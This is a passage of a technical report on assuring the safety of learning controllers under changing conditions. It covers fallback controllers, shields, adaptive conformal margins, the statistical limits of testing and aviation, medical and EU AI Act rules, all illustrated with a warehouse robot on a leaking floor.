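The formula assumes that the engineer knows both distributions, that the observations are independent, and that the change is abrupt and lasting. Engineers often know the distributions only partly, especially the one after the change, and Cooper and Meyn (2025) address this case in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*. If the engineer sets the detector for a fault rate of 2% after the change, but the robot's rate rises only to 1.3%, the score still tends to fall and the alarm goes off only by chance.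 Faults that come in bunches, for example because one corner is always slippery, can set off the alarm when nothing has changed. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes an extension to dependent observations, which requires the average evidence per observation to settle at a constant. The detector also needs data from wherever the change happened, so Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, make their agent keep trying every action.

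### Handing control to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller is normally in control, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified controller when necessary. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the verified controller only has to maintain or recover safety, not do the job well. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

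The system has to switch to the verified controller while that controller can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the verified controller keeps the system safe from then on. A common rule is to shrink this set by the furthest the system can move in one time step and switch at the edge of the smaller set.

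For the robot, the fallback is full braking, which takes 1 metre from full speed on the dry floor. The robot moves 0.2 metres between decisions, so the fallback starts when the robot is 1.2 metres from a pallet. After the leak, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so this is too late. The barrier function that assumed dry-floor braking had the same problem. Detecting the leak when the fallback starts would not help, because the robot is already 0.8 metres past the last point from which it could have stopped.

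In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off in setting this boundary. Overestimating the recoverable set is unsafe, while underestimating it makes the system switch away from the learned controller earlier than necessary. They certify separate recoverable sets for different conditions in advance, and the decision module then uses these to assemble a set for the current context. It can also choose between several fallback controllers. On a path-following robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, less than a tenth of the time between control steps. With this method, the warehouse robot could use a boundary of 1.2 metres on dry floors and 2.2 metres on wet ones, but only if the engineers have analysed wet floors beforehand and the robot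 can detect that it is on one.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although they sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checks still rely on predictions of where each aircraft will go, so they too can fail if the aircraft no longer responds as the model predicts.

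### Shields and the models behind them

A shield blocks individual unsafe actions instead of replacing the whole controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or overrides the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Both versions use an abstract model of the environment.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that calculates the risk of every action in every state from such a model and blocks actions above a chosen threshold. In one test environment, the agent crosses slippery ground near lava, with a fixed 0.1 probability of slipping sideways. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and a slip on one tile would land the agent in the lava. The shield lets the agent step onto that tile. If the ground gets wetter and the probability of slipping rises to 0.3, the shield continues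 to allow the step because its model still contains the 0.1 probability.

A shield can also learn its model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a set of models that contains the true one with high probability, and permits only behaviour that is safe under all of them. This protects against estimation error in an environment that stays the same. After a change, extra data from the old conditions can make the shield less safe. If the robot has made 10,000 late stops on the dry floor with a collision rate of 1%, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Recording more dry stops narrows this interval, so a smaller change in the true collision rate is enough to put it outside.

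*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield while the agent learns, but it also assumes a static environment. It describes earlier shields that adapt to changes in the environment, but these assume full access to the formula for the environment's dynamics. A robot with that access could recalculate its shield after a leak, once it knew how slippery the floor had become.

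### Margins that widen after errors

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to any prediction and doesn't need a model of the errors. If 90% of the robot's last 1,000 predictions of its stopping distance were off by less than 10 centimetres, a 10-centimetre margin should cover the next stop with a probability of about 90%. This holds if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A leak breaks this assumption because the long stops all come at the end.

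Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, does without the assumption. The margin at step $t$ is the size that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors did not exceed. After each outcome, the method adjusts $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the margin. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, which narrows the margin.

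Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the data, the average miss rate over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With the same settings and $\alpha_1=0.1$, this is $181/T$. The robot may therefore miss up to 28% of the time over its first 1,000 stops, but at most 11.8% over its first 10,000.

When $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite and the next outcome cannot fall outside it, so $\alpha_t$ stays close to the range between 0 and 1. The long-run miss rate must then match the target. This proof doesn't depend on the quality of the predictions. A robot that never learned about the leak could satisfy the theorem by alternating between margins that are too narrow and margins that are infinite, which would prevent it from moving.

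The theorem also allows misses to cluster right after a change. If $\alpha_t$ is 0.1 when the pipe leaks and old errors still determine the margin, the robot can miss 23 times in a row before the margin becomes infinite. Over 10,000 stops, the target allows about 1,000 misses, so these 23 hardly affect the average. With $\gamma=0.05$, three misses would make the margin infinite, but Gibbs and Candès warn that a larger step size makes the margin more volatile. They also prove that the miss rate is close to the target on most individual steps, but only for small shifts and under further assumptions. Finally, the method requires each outcome before the next prediction, but if the robot hits a pallet, there is no measurement of how long it would have taken to stop.

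### What happens when ACI controls a robot?

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses ACI in a shield for robots whose mass, friction and other properties vary. A neural network estimates the current dynamics from recent experience and predicts the next state for several candidate actions. The shield blocks any action whose predicted distance from danger is smaller than the margin. If every candidate fails, the shield picks the one with the best safety score.

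Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the rate at which predictions miss their margins and $\bar\epsilon$ allows for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. With $\delta=2\%$, as in their experiments, and $\bar\epsilon=5\%$, the limit is 6.9%. They acknowledge that guaranteeing $\bar\epsilon=0$ would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

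In simulations, Kwon and colleagues drew the hidden properties from the range 0.3–1.7 during training and from 0.15–0.3 and 1.7–2.5 in tests. Combined with a training method that discourages risky behaviour, the shield balanced reward and safety better than six other safe learning algorithms, even though those algorithms were given the true properties. The full safety check ran on 7–29% of steps, and episodes took 5–45% longer to compute. Each result comes from only three training runs, and the properties varied between episodes rather than during them, so the tests do not show how well the shield would work if a leak began halfway through a trip. Kwon and colleagues also warn of "false confidence" in conditions that the training data cover poorly.

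Standard ACI responds the same way to a near-miss and a crash. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes the margin grow more after severe violations by replacing $\mathrm{err}_t$ with $\mathrm{err}_t(1+\beta c_t)$, where $c_t$ is the severity from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how much severity counts. In the long run, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps then have violations, and the average severity per step is at most $\alpha/\beta$.

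With $\alpha=0.1$ on MountainCar, a standard test problem, the controller broke its limit in 5.98% of steps with standard ACI and in 1.53% with the new method, which is still about 150 violations in 10,000 steps. On another problem, where the dynamics varied over time and $\alpha$ was 0.5, the system at first left the permitted region with both methods. It recovered after ten violations with standard ACI and after one with the new method.

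The theory assumes that there is always an action that satisfies the constraint, however wide the margin. Wu and colleagues suggest ensuring this with a recovery policy, such as emergency braking or hovering. Their guarantee therefore depends on the same kind of fallback as Simplex, and the leak can invalidate it in the same way.

Other conformal methods prepare for a shift in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) widens the margins to cover shifts up to an assumed size and triggers a safety override when it predicts a violation. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from an initial policy assumed to be safe. The leak could cause a larger shift than assumed or make the initial policy unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) concludes that adaptive conformal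 prediction "generally fails to provide probabilistic control guarantees".

### When is monitoring enough?

Monitoring can prevent harm if a hazard becomes detectable early enough for the system to raise an alarm and reach a safe state. Tyre wear meets this condition. Suppose wear lengthens the robot's stopping distance by 5 centimetres over a month, and individual stops vary with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If the variation follows a normal distribution, each stop then provides 0.125 nats of evidence, and detection takes about 110 stops at a rate of one false alarm per million stops. A robot that keeps half a metre in reserve can make these stops without hitting anything. After the alarm it can still brake to a standstill, which is a safe state in most parts of a warehouse.

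The leak is harder to handle because it is sudden, and a failed stop may be the first sign of it. A moisture sensor at the entrance to the aisle would provide an earlier sign. The robot could also drive at no more than 1.4 metres per second near pallets, which is 30% below its top speed. Braking from 1.2 metres away would then be enough on a wet or dry floor, even if the robot had not noticed the leak. This is robustness. A reliable detector could let the robot regain some of the lost speed when the floor is dry.

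Some systems cannot use stopping as a fallback. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback controller has to keep flying it. If ice on the wings has changed how the aircraft responds, both the learned controller and the fallback may be relying on an outdated model.

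## Can testing take the place of a theorem?

Testing needs no model of the dynamics. Engineers run the system, count its failures and infer how often it will fail in future. This works well for common failures, but confirming the very low failure rates that aviation requires would take hundreds of thousands of years. If the system is a learning agent in a changing environment, the test may also have to start again every few weeks.

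### What a clean record shows

Suppose the warehouse robot has a collision on each trip with probability $p$, independently of its other trips. The chance of $n$ trips without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. After such a record, engineers can rule out with 95% confidence every $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value left is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

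A robot with 1,000 clean trips may therefore still collide on three trips in a thousand.

The same rule works for hours and miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) applies it to self-driving cars. American roads have 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, at about the human rate, estimating the cars' rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

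*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a stricter limit for civil airliners of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. The limit officially excludes software faults, an exemption Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable. The limit is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But by the $3/n$ rule, showing that a system meets the limit requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years.

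Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record implies about the future. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the system and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance that the next $t$ hours will also be free of failures is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 1,000 hours without a failure, this chance is 99% for the next ten hours but only 50% for the next thousand. Prior knowledge can justify more confidence, but to conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the system will probably run for a million hours without a failure, the observer must have believed roughly that before the test.

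Faster tests help when a system receives inputs infrequently. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a permitted failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour mission and tests that take a tenth of a second per input. A system that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing, but one that receives ten inputs a second, as the robot does, needs more than a million years. A simulator could run faster than the real robot, but then the evidence again depends on a model of the dynamics.

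### When the clock restarts

These calculations assume a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that a varying rate requires even more testing, because engineers have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

Suppose the environment or the policy changes every 1,000 hours and earlier evidence no longer counts. Testing one robot can then never establish a failure rate below 0.003 per hour, or one failure every two weeks. That rate is three million times the limit for airliners, and testing can establish it only just before the next change. Testing more robots helps if they share the same policy and conditions.

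| Robots | Total hours between changes | Lowest failure rate they can show, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $3\times10^{-3}$ |
| 100 | 100,000 | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
| 10,000 | 10 million | $3\times10^{-7}$ |
| 3 million | 3 billion | $10^{-9}$ |

If each robot learns from its own experience, their policies drift apart and engineers can no longer simply add up the hours.

Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. A bug fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the fix except another long run without failures. Reliability growth models are meant to avoid that long run by extrapolating from the times between successive failures, on the assumption that the program keeps improving in a regular way. The returns from testing diminish quickly because it finds the most frequent faults first. In the tests of one command and control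 system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for six other programs to the level that aviation requires and found that finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

### Carrying evidence across a change

Engineers can still use some of their evidence from before a change if they can bound how much the change raises the failure rate. If it multiplies the rate by at most ten, 3 billion failure-free hours before the change still show a rate below $10^{-8}$ after it. The factor of ten is hard to justify. The leak, for example, multiplies the chance of a collision after late braking by 91.

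Another approach relies on the record of past updates. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, again for an observer without prior knowledge. By the same formula, a robot that has stayed safe through 50 updates has about a 2% chance of becoming unsafe at the next. This assumes that all updates are alike and independent, so 50 safe adjustments to worn tyres would count as evidence that an adjustment to a leak will also be safe.

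Even with this assumption, the record has to be extremely long. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability that an assumption is true and, to be cautious, counting every case where it is false as a failure. Here the assumption is that an update leaves the robot safe. With one update every 1,000 hours, a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour allows one harmful update in a million. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that harmful updates are this rare takes 3 million harmless updates in a row, or 3 billion hours, which is as long as it would take to test a robot that never changes.

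The missing evidence has to come from elsewhere, often from experts. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) predicts that expert judgement will remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. But a small doubt can outweigh a strong claim. If an expert is 99% sure that the robot fails on fewer than one trip in a million, but cannot rule out that it otherwise fails every time, the chance of failure on the next trip may still be about 1%.

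Engineers can also test a robot's ability to adapt by treating each change as one trial. They could wet the floor of a test hall 300 times, as a leak would, without warning the robot. If it never hits anything, the chance of a collision after such a leak is at most about 1%. This result still holds after the robot's policy changes only if the robot keeps learning as well as it did in the tests, and it does not cover oil or ice.

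### What experience has shown on the road

Experience can be convincing for harms that are frequent enough to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By the company's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a difference of 55. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. According to Clubic, Waymo still has too few miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

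The miles also span many software updates and changes in the operating environment, and Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that each one may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or 3.8 million a week. If weekly updates cancelled all earlier evidence, a week without any deaths would show only that the rate was below about 78 per 100 million miles, some 70 times the human rate. An update rarely changes everything, so discarding all earlier miles is too pessimistic, but there is no generally accepted way to calculate how much they should still count.

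Test results from one environment may not hold in another. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about freeway driving. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that California suspended the company's driverless freeway operations after its cars repeatedly entered restricted areas, including a construction zone. Waymo describes its crash statistics as retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready.

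### The case for letting agents keep learning

Freezing the policy does not keep the old evidence valid if the environment changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed agents should therefore keep learning when two conditions hold. The agent must still receive a trustworthy reward signal after deployment, and it must be unable to find the best policy because the environment is too complex or training is too short. They call this measurable deployment. A program that plays checkers perfectly doesn't meet the second condition and can stop learning.

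They object to the usual practice of freezing a policy mainly because the policy gets worse until engineers notice and retrain it. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint rusts, the frozen policy eventually fails, while an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance. They also respond to the argument that fixed policies are safer because engineers can test them exhaustively. Such a policy, they say, either degrades or needs human intervention, and both are risky. This shows that freezing has risks, but not that learning has smaller ones. Which is riskier depends on how quickly the frozen policy degrades and how much harm the agent does while it learns.

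Behdin and colleagues describe two commercial deployments. One of them, Cursor Tab, suggests edits to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers update the model every one and a half to two hours, using data on how programmers responded to the latest version. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The volume of use also makes testing easier. If all requests go to the current model, it handles about 33 million in a two-hour cycle, enough to detect quite rare failures before the next update, provided that someone or something recognises them as failures.

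In 2021, the ride company Lyft introduced a learning algorithm to match drivers with passengers. Every match moves a driver, which changes which matches are possible next. Before the full launch, Lyft ran switchback experiments, in which it alternated between the old and new policies in live operation and compared the results. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, passengers waited less, and annual revenue rose by over $30 million.

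Both cases show that companies can run continual learning at scale and profit from it. The reported figures do not separate the benefit of constant updates from that of a better algorithm. They also come from settings where mistakes do little harm, such as when a programmer ignores a bad suggestion or a passenger waits a few more minutes. Behdin and colleagues recommend further safeguards, including continuous monitoring, fallback policies, and deliberately changing rewards or observations during development to see how the agent responds.

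### The case for proof

A proof can cover situations that have never occurred. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a family of systems that combine a world model, which describes how the environment behaves, a safety specification, which defines what the system must not cause, and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may also be an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

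The world model is hard to keep accurate. Littlewood and Strigini had already raised this objection to proofs about software in general. A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Bridge builders allow for such differences by making the structure stronger than their calculations require, but software engineers often have no comparable measure of stress for setting a safety margin. Proofs can also contain errors, although Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce them.

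*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers the main objection. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it need not be complete, and it should be cautious where feasible. For the robot's brakes, the model needs only a lower limit on grip, as with barrier functions. Assuming half of the dry floor's grip covers the leak and gives the earlier speed limit of 1.4 metres per second. If the model also allows for spilled oil, with a tenth of the dry floor's grip, the limit falls to 0.63 metres per second.

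Behdin and colleagues assume that the world is always too complex for an agent to represent fully. The proposal is compatible with this assumption because a cautious model can be much simpler than the world. For example, a single lower limit on grip covers many different floors. The assumption is more of a problem when safety depends on how people behave. If the model includes everything pedestrians could physically do, the robot can't move near them, but a model that rules out some of their behavior could be wrong. Physical knowledge can justify a limit on grip without 3 billion hours of data, but there is no comparable basis for a limit on what people will do.

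### Losses that an average can't offset

A robot that takes a slow route can make up the lost seconds later, so its average performance is a sensible basis for deciding whether to use it. Behdin and colleagues point out that average reward is no longer a sensible basis when failures are irreversible, because it relies on the assumption that the agent's long-run results do not depend on where it starts.

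Suppose a learning robot earns 0.9 per delivery and a cautious robot that doesn't learn earns 0.6, but the learner has a 1% chance of wrecking itself each time the environment changes. Over ten periods between changes, the learner earns 43% more on average. Over 300 periods, it earns less than half as much as the cautious robot on average, because it has only a 5% chance of surviving them all. A ten-period test would therefore favour the wrong robot for long-term use.

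An operator who can replace a lost robot can add the replacement's price to the calculation and still compare averages. But faster deliveries don't compensate an injured person, so for injuries the relevant figure is the injury rate, compared with that of the alternative. In surgery, for example, Littlewood and Strigini point out that humans fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Even so, a lower total number of injuries may not be enough to justify a new system, because, as Koopman notes, it can shift risk from one group of people to another.

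Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting the functions that prevent serious harm into separate, simple subsystems. The robot could learn its routes and speeds while a fixed emergency brake that updates never change stops it in front of obstacles. Engineers can use 30,000 successful staged stops to show that the brake fails in fewer than one emergency in 10,000. At one stop a minute, the tests take 500 hours, which fits between two changes. If emergencies arise at most once in 1,000 hours, the collision rate is then below $10^{-7}$ per hour.

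This calculation holds only if real emergencies resemble the staged ones. A learning agent that starts to drive faster or carry heavier loads can put the brake in situations the tests did not include, even though the brake has not changed. A leak can make emergencies more frequent and the brake less effective at the same time.

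## How do regulators and certifiers treat systems that keep learning?

A robot that keeps learning may differ from day to day from the version engineers tested, so it is harder to keep approved for years than an emergency brake that never changes. Aviation authorities therefore require learning to stop before a system enters service. American medical device law and the EU AI Act allow some changes after approval if the manufacturer has described them in advance. These rules are mostly meant to control versions and the evidence for each one. The lack of mathematical guarantees for learning systems also matters, but less directly.

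### Learned and learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and their equipment. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) distinguishes learned AI, which is static once in operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing during operation. According to the roadmap, safety depends on whether the designer still has direct control over the algorithm.

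Designers of learned systems can keep improving them by recording data in service, training on the data and releasing a new version, but each version has to go through safety assurance again. Safety assurance means all the work and documents that justify calling the remaining risks acceptable. It limits how often designers can update a system, because they can't release a new version until this evidence is ready. A robot that drives with a fixed policy by day and retrains at night therefore counts as a learned system, provided someone assures every new policy before the robot drives with it.

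If a robot's policy changes while it is driving, "it is not possible to qualify each version", as the FAA writes of learning systems in its roadmap. Assurance would have to cover the learning itself, either through safeguards in the operating environment or as part of the learning process. The FAA warns that such a system may learn something inaccurate, or something that does not generalise, and lose its initial safety. It suggests that new regulations may be necessary, for example on active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

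The FAA gives lower priority to assurance methods for AI that keeps learning in operation, and expects these methods to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years. For highly critical systems that stop learning before deployment, it considers internationally harmonised methods possible within three to five years. The FAA roadmap's schedule of guidance, standards and research has no item devoted to learning in operation.

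A lack of traceability cannot explain why regulators treat networks that keep learning differently from frozen ones. In conventional engineering, the designer derives each detailed requirement from a more general one, so an inspector can trace the requirements for the whole aircraft down to a line of code. In a neural network with thousands of weights, no requirement explains any particular weight, whether the network is frozen or keeps learning. Yet the FAA is preparing to certify frozen networks.

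Responsibility explains more of it. The roadmap holds the designer responsible for what the system does, unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere, and avoids describing AI in human terms because this can obscure who is responsible. A designer who has tested a version can reasonably answer for it. If the warehouse robot learns unsafe behaviour at the operator's site, the cause may be the designer's algorithm, the operator's data or the leak. The designer could still agree to answer for every policy the robot might learn, but would need some reason to believe that none of them is dangerous.

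An adaptation guarantee could supply that reason if it covered every version the learning process can produce. Regret bounds don't, since they allow terrible policies as long as the total loss stays low. SafeAdapt's certificate does cover every version, but only on the original task, so it would not help the certifier with the wet floor.

### Europe's ban on learning in service

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the FAA by proposing rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a set of specifications for trustworthy AI that it presents as its response to the EU AI Act. The specifications are still a proposal. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the different branches of aviation.

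Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article, quotes the agency as saying that continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". The agency expects manufacturers to train offline and introduce each update through a controlled and documented change. They must also monitor the system in service for deviations and new risks.

EASA argues in the article that these limits keep innovation within manageable boundaries and make any adaptation auditable. Engineers call this configuration control, meaning that the operator always knows which version is running, what changed since the last one and who approved it. After an accident, investigators can load the policy that was in control. A robot that updated its weights after every trip would have to store every version to allow this, and even then nobody would have examined each version before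 the robot drove with it.

EASA also describes the ban as an initial boundary, alongside a limit on how critical an AI system's function may be, and has not claimed that safe adaptation is impossible. Its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026), lists configuration control among the elements of AI assurance. It also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. These questions make sense for a frozen system too, because its environment can still change.

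The ban applies to learning, not autonomy. EASA sorts systems by how much they decide for themselves, from Level 1, which assists a human, to Level 3, which can act without one. A frozen policy can be at Level 3, and a program that only makes suggestions is at Level 1 even if it keeps learning. In June 2026 the agency released a draft that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3 (EASA, 2026). Neither extension implies learning in service, since engineers can train a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze it.

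### Where a missing bound does restrict use

An unsolved theoretical problem does hold back certification in Europe in one respect. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level from A to E based on what its failure could cause, with A for potentially catastrophic failures and D for minor ones. In the 2024 edition of its guidance, EASA says it will at first accept supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, only below level B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D.

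This is because the expected methods for meeting some of the harder objectives are not ready. EASA gives the example of generalisation bounds for unsupervised learning. In that edition, EASA left reinforcement learning for later.

The bound by Majumdar and colleagues shows how far such results are from meeting level A. Suppose each training environment is one hour of flight, training moves the policy 50 nats from its starting point, as in the earlier example, and the designer wants 95% confidence. To shrink the gap in failure rate between training and new environments to the airliner limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, the bound requires about $4\times10^{19}$ training environments. A sharper version for policies that never fail in training requires about 66 billion, or 66 billion hours of flight, compared with 3 billion hours for plain testing.

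So better generalisation bounds could allow machine learning in more critical functions. They would not by themselves lift the ban on learning in service, because the objective concerns how a model that no longer changes performs on new data.

### Changes described in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, many of which now contain trained models. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since the law changed in 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

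In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to include three things in such a plan. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. An impact assessment evaluates the benefits and risks of the changes, including their effects on one another. The device's intended use must stay the same throughout.

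For example, the plan for a program that finds tumours in scans might be to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan could require that the new version still find at least 90% of tumours in an independent set of images and do no worse on images from the old scanners. If the new version fails, the old one stays in use.

Such a plan can even cover updates that software installs automatically or that differ between hospitals. In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to state which kind of update it intends. The FDA is therefore more open to learning after approval than the aviation authorities are. It does not ask for a theorem about the learning algorithm, because the tests apply to each updated version. However, like the uncertainty set in robust planning, the plan helps only with changes that someone anticipated.

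The EU AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

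The Act adds one requirement about learning itself. Providers must reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs become the input for its later learning. The warehouse robot can enter a similar loop if it slows down after a leak and then collects data only on slow stops.

The Act's obligations take effect in phases, as EASA notes, and reach aviation through the agency's own rules. The Act provides for systems that continue to learn, so the ban in aviation is a stricter limit that EASA chose.

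| Rules | Learning in operation | Evidence before a change takes effect | Main reason for the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, learned AI | None; designers retrain between versions | Assurance of every version, in proportion to risk | The designer must be able to answer for each version |
| FAA, learning AI | A research topic | Undecided | Nobody can qualify every version |
| EASA's proposal | Not allowed in certified environments | Tests and a documented change | Configuration control |
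| FDA change plans | Possible within the authorised plan | Tests against criteria fixed in advance | Safety and effectiveness after each change |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Possible if the provider determined the changes in advance | Conformity assessment that includes the planned changes | Continued compliance; feedback loops |

### The robot's new policy at six in the morning

Suppose a pipe leaks in the afternoon, and the warehouse robot, running version 41 of its policy, makes 50 deliveries on the wet floor before the evening. That night a server trains version 42, which brakes earlier on wet floors, and finishes six hours before the morning shift. None of these regimes was written for this robot, but each can serve as a model for deciding whether the robot may use version 42.

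Under the aviation approach, the engineers first check whether wet floors are among the conditions they approved the robot for. If not, they have to extend the approval before assessing the update. Halldale reports that EASA's proposal calls for independent data sets that represent the operating conditions, so the engineers cannot use the 50 afternoon deliveries for both training and testing.

The engineers therefore wet a test lane and stage emergency stops. At one stop a minute, they can complete 360 by six o'clock. If the robot never hits anything, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one of every 120 wet stops. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 stops, which would take 84 robots testing the same version all night. A simulator would be much faster, but the engineers would have to be able to trust its model of the wet floor.

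Suppose the operator has a change plan modelled on the FDA's. Under the plan, an update may make the robot start braking up to 1.5 metres earlier. The update must be trained on at least 200 recorded stops from two aisles and must complete 300 staged stops without a collision. Version 42 passes the staged stops, but it learned from only 50 deliveries in one aisle, so the plan does not permit the update and version 41 remains in service.

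However, version 41 still brakes as if the floor were dry. Change control treats the last approved version as the safe choice, which is sensible when only the software changes. After a leak, the approved version may be more dangerous than the updated one. The plan therefore needs a rule for mornings when neither version is acceptable, such as closing the aisle or limiting the robot to 1.4 metres per second near pallets.

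If the robot counted as a high-risk system under the AI Act, an adjustment to wet floors would need no new conformity assessment as long as the provider had determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. An unforeseen adjustment that affected the robot's compliance with the safety requirements would count as a substantial modification and need a new assessment, which the provider would be unlikely to complete before six o'clock.

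### Would a theorem change the decision?

The engineers could approve version 42 on tests alone if they had enough robots in the test hall, or enough recorded stops, to satisfy the plan. The learning algorithm would need no proven guarantee about adaptation, because the engineers examine what it produces. EASA reasons similarly about AI tools in aviation organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

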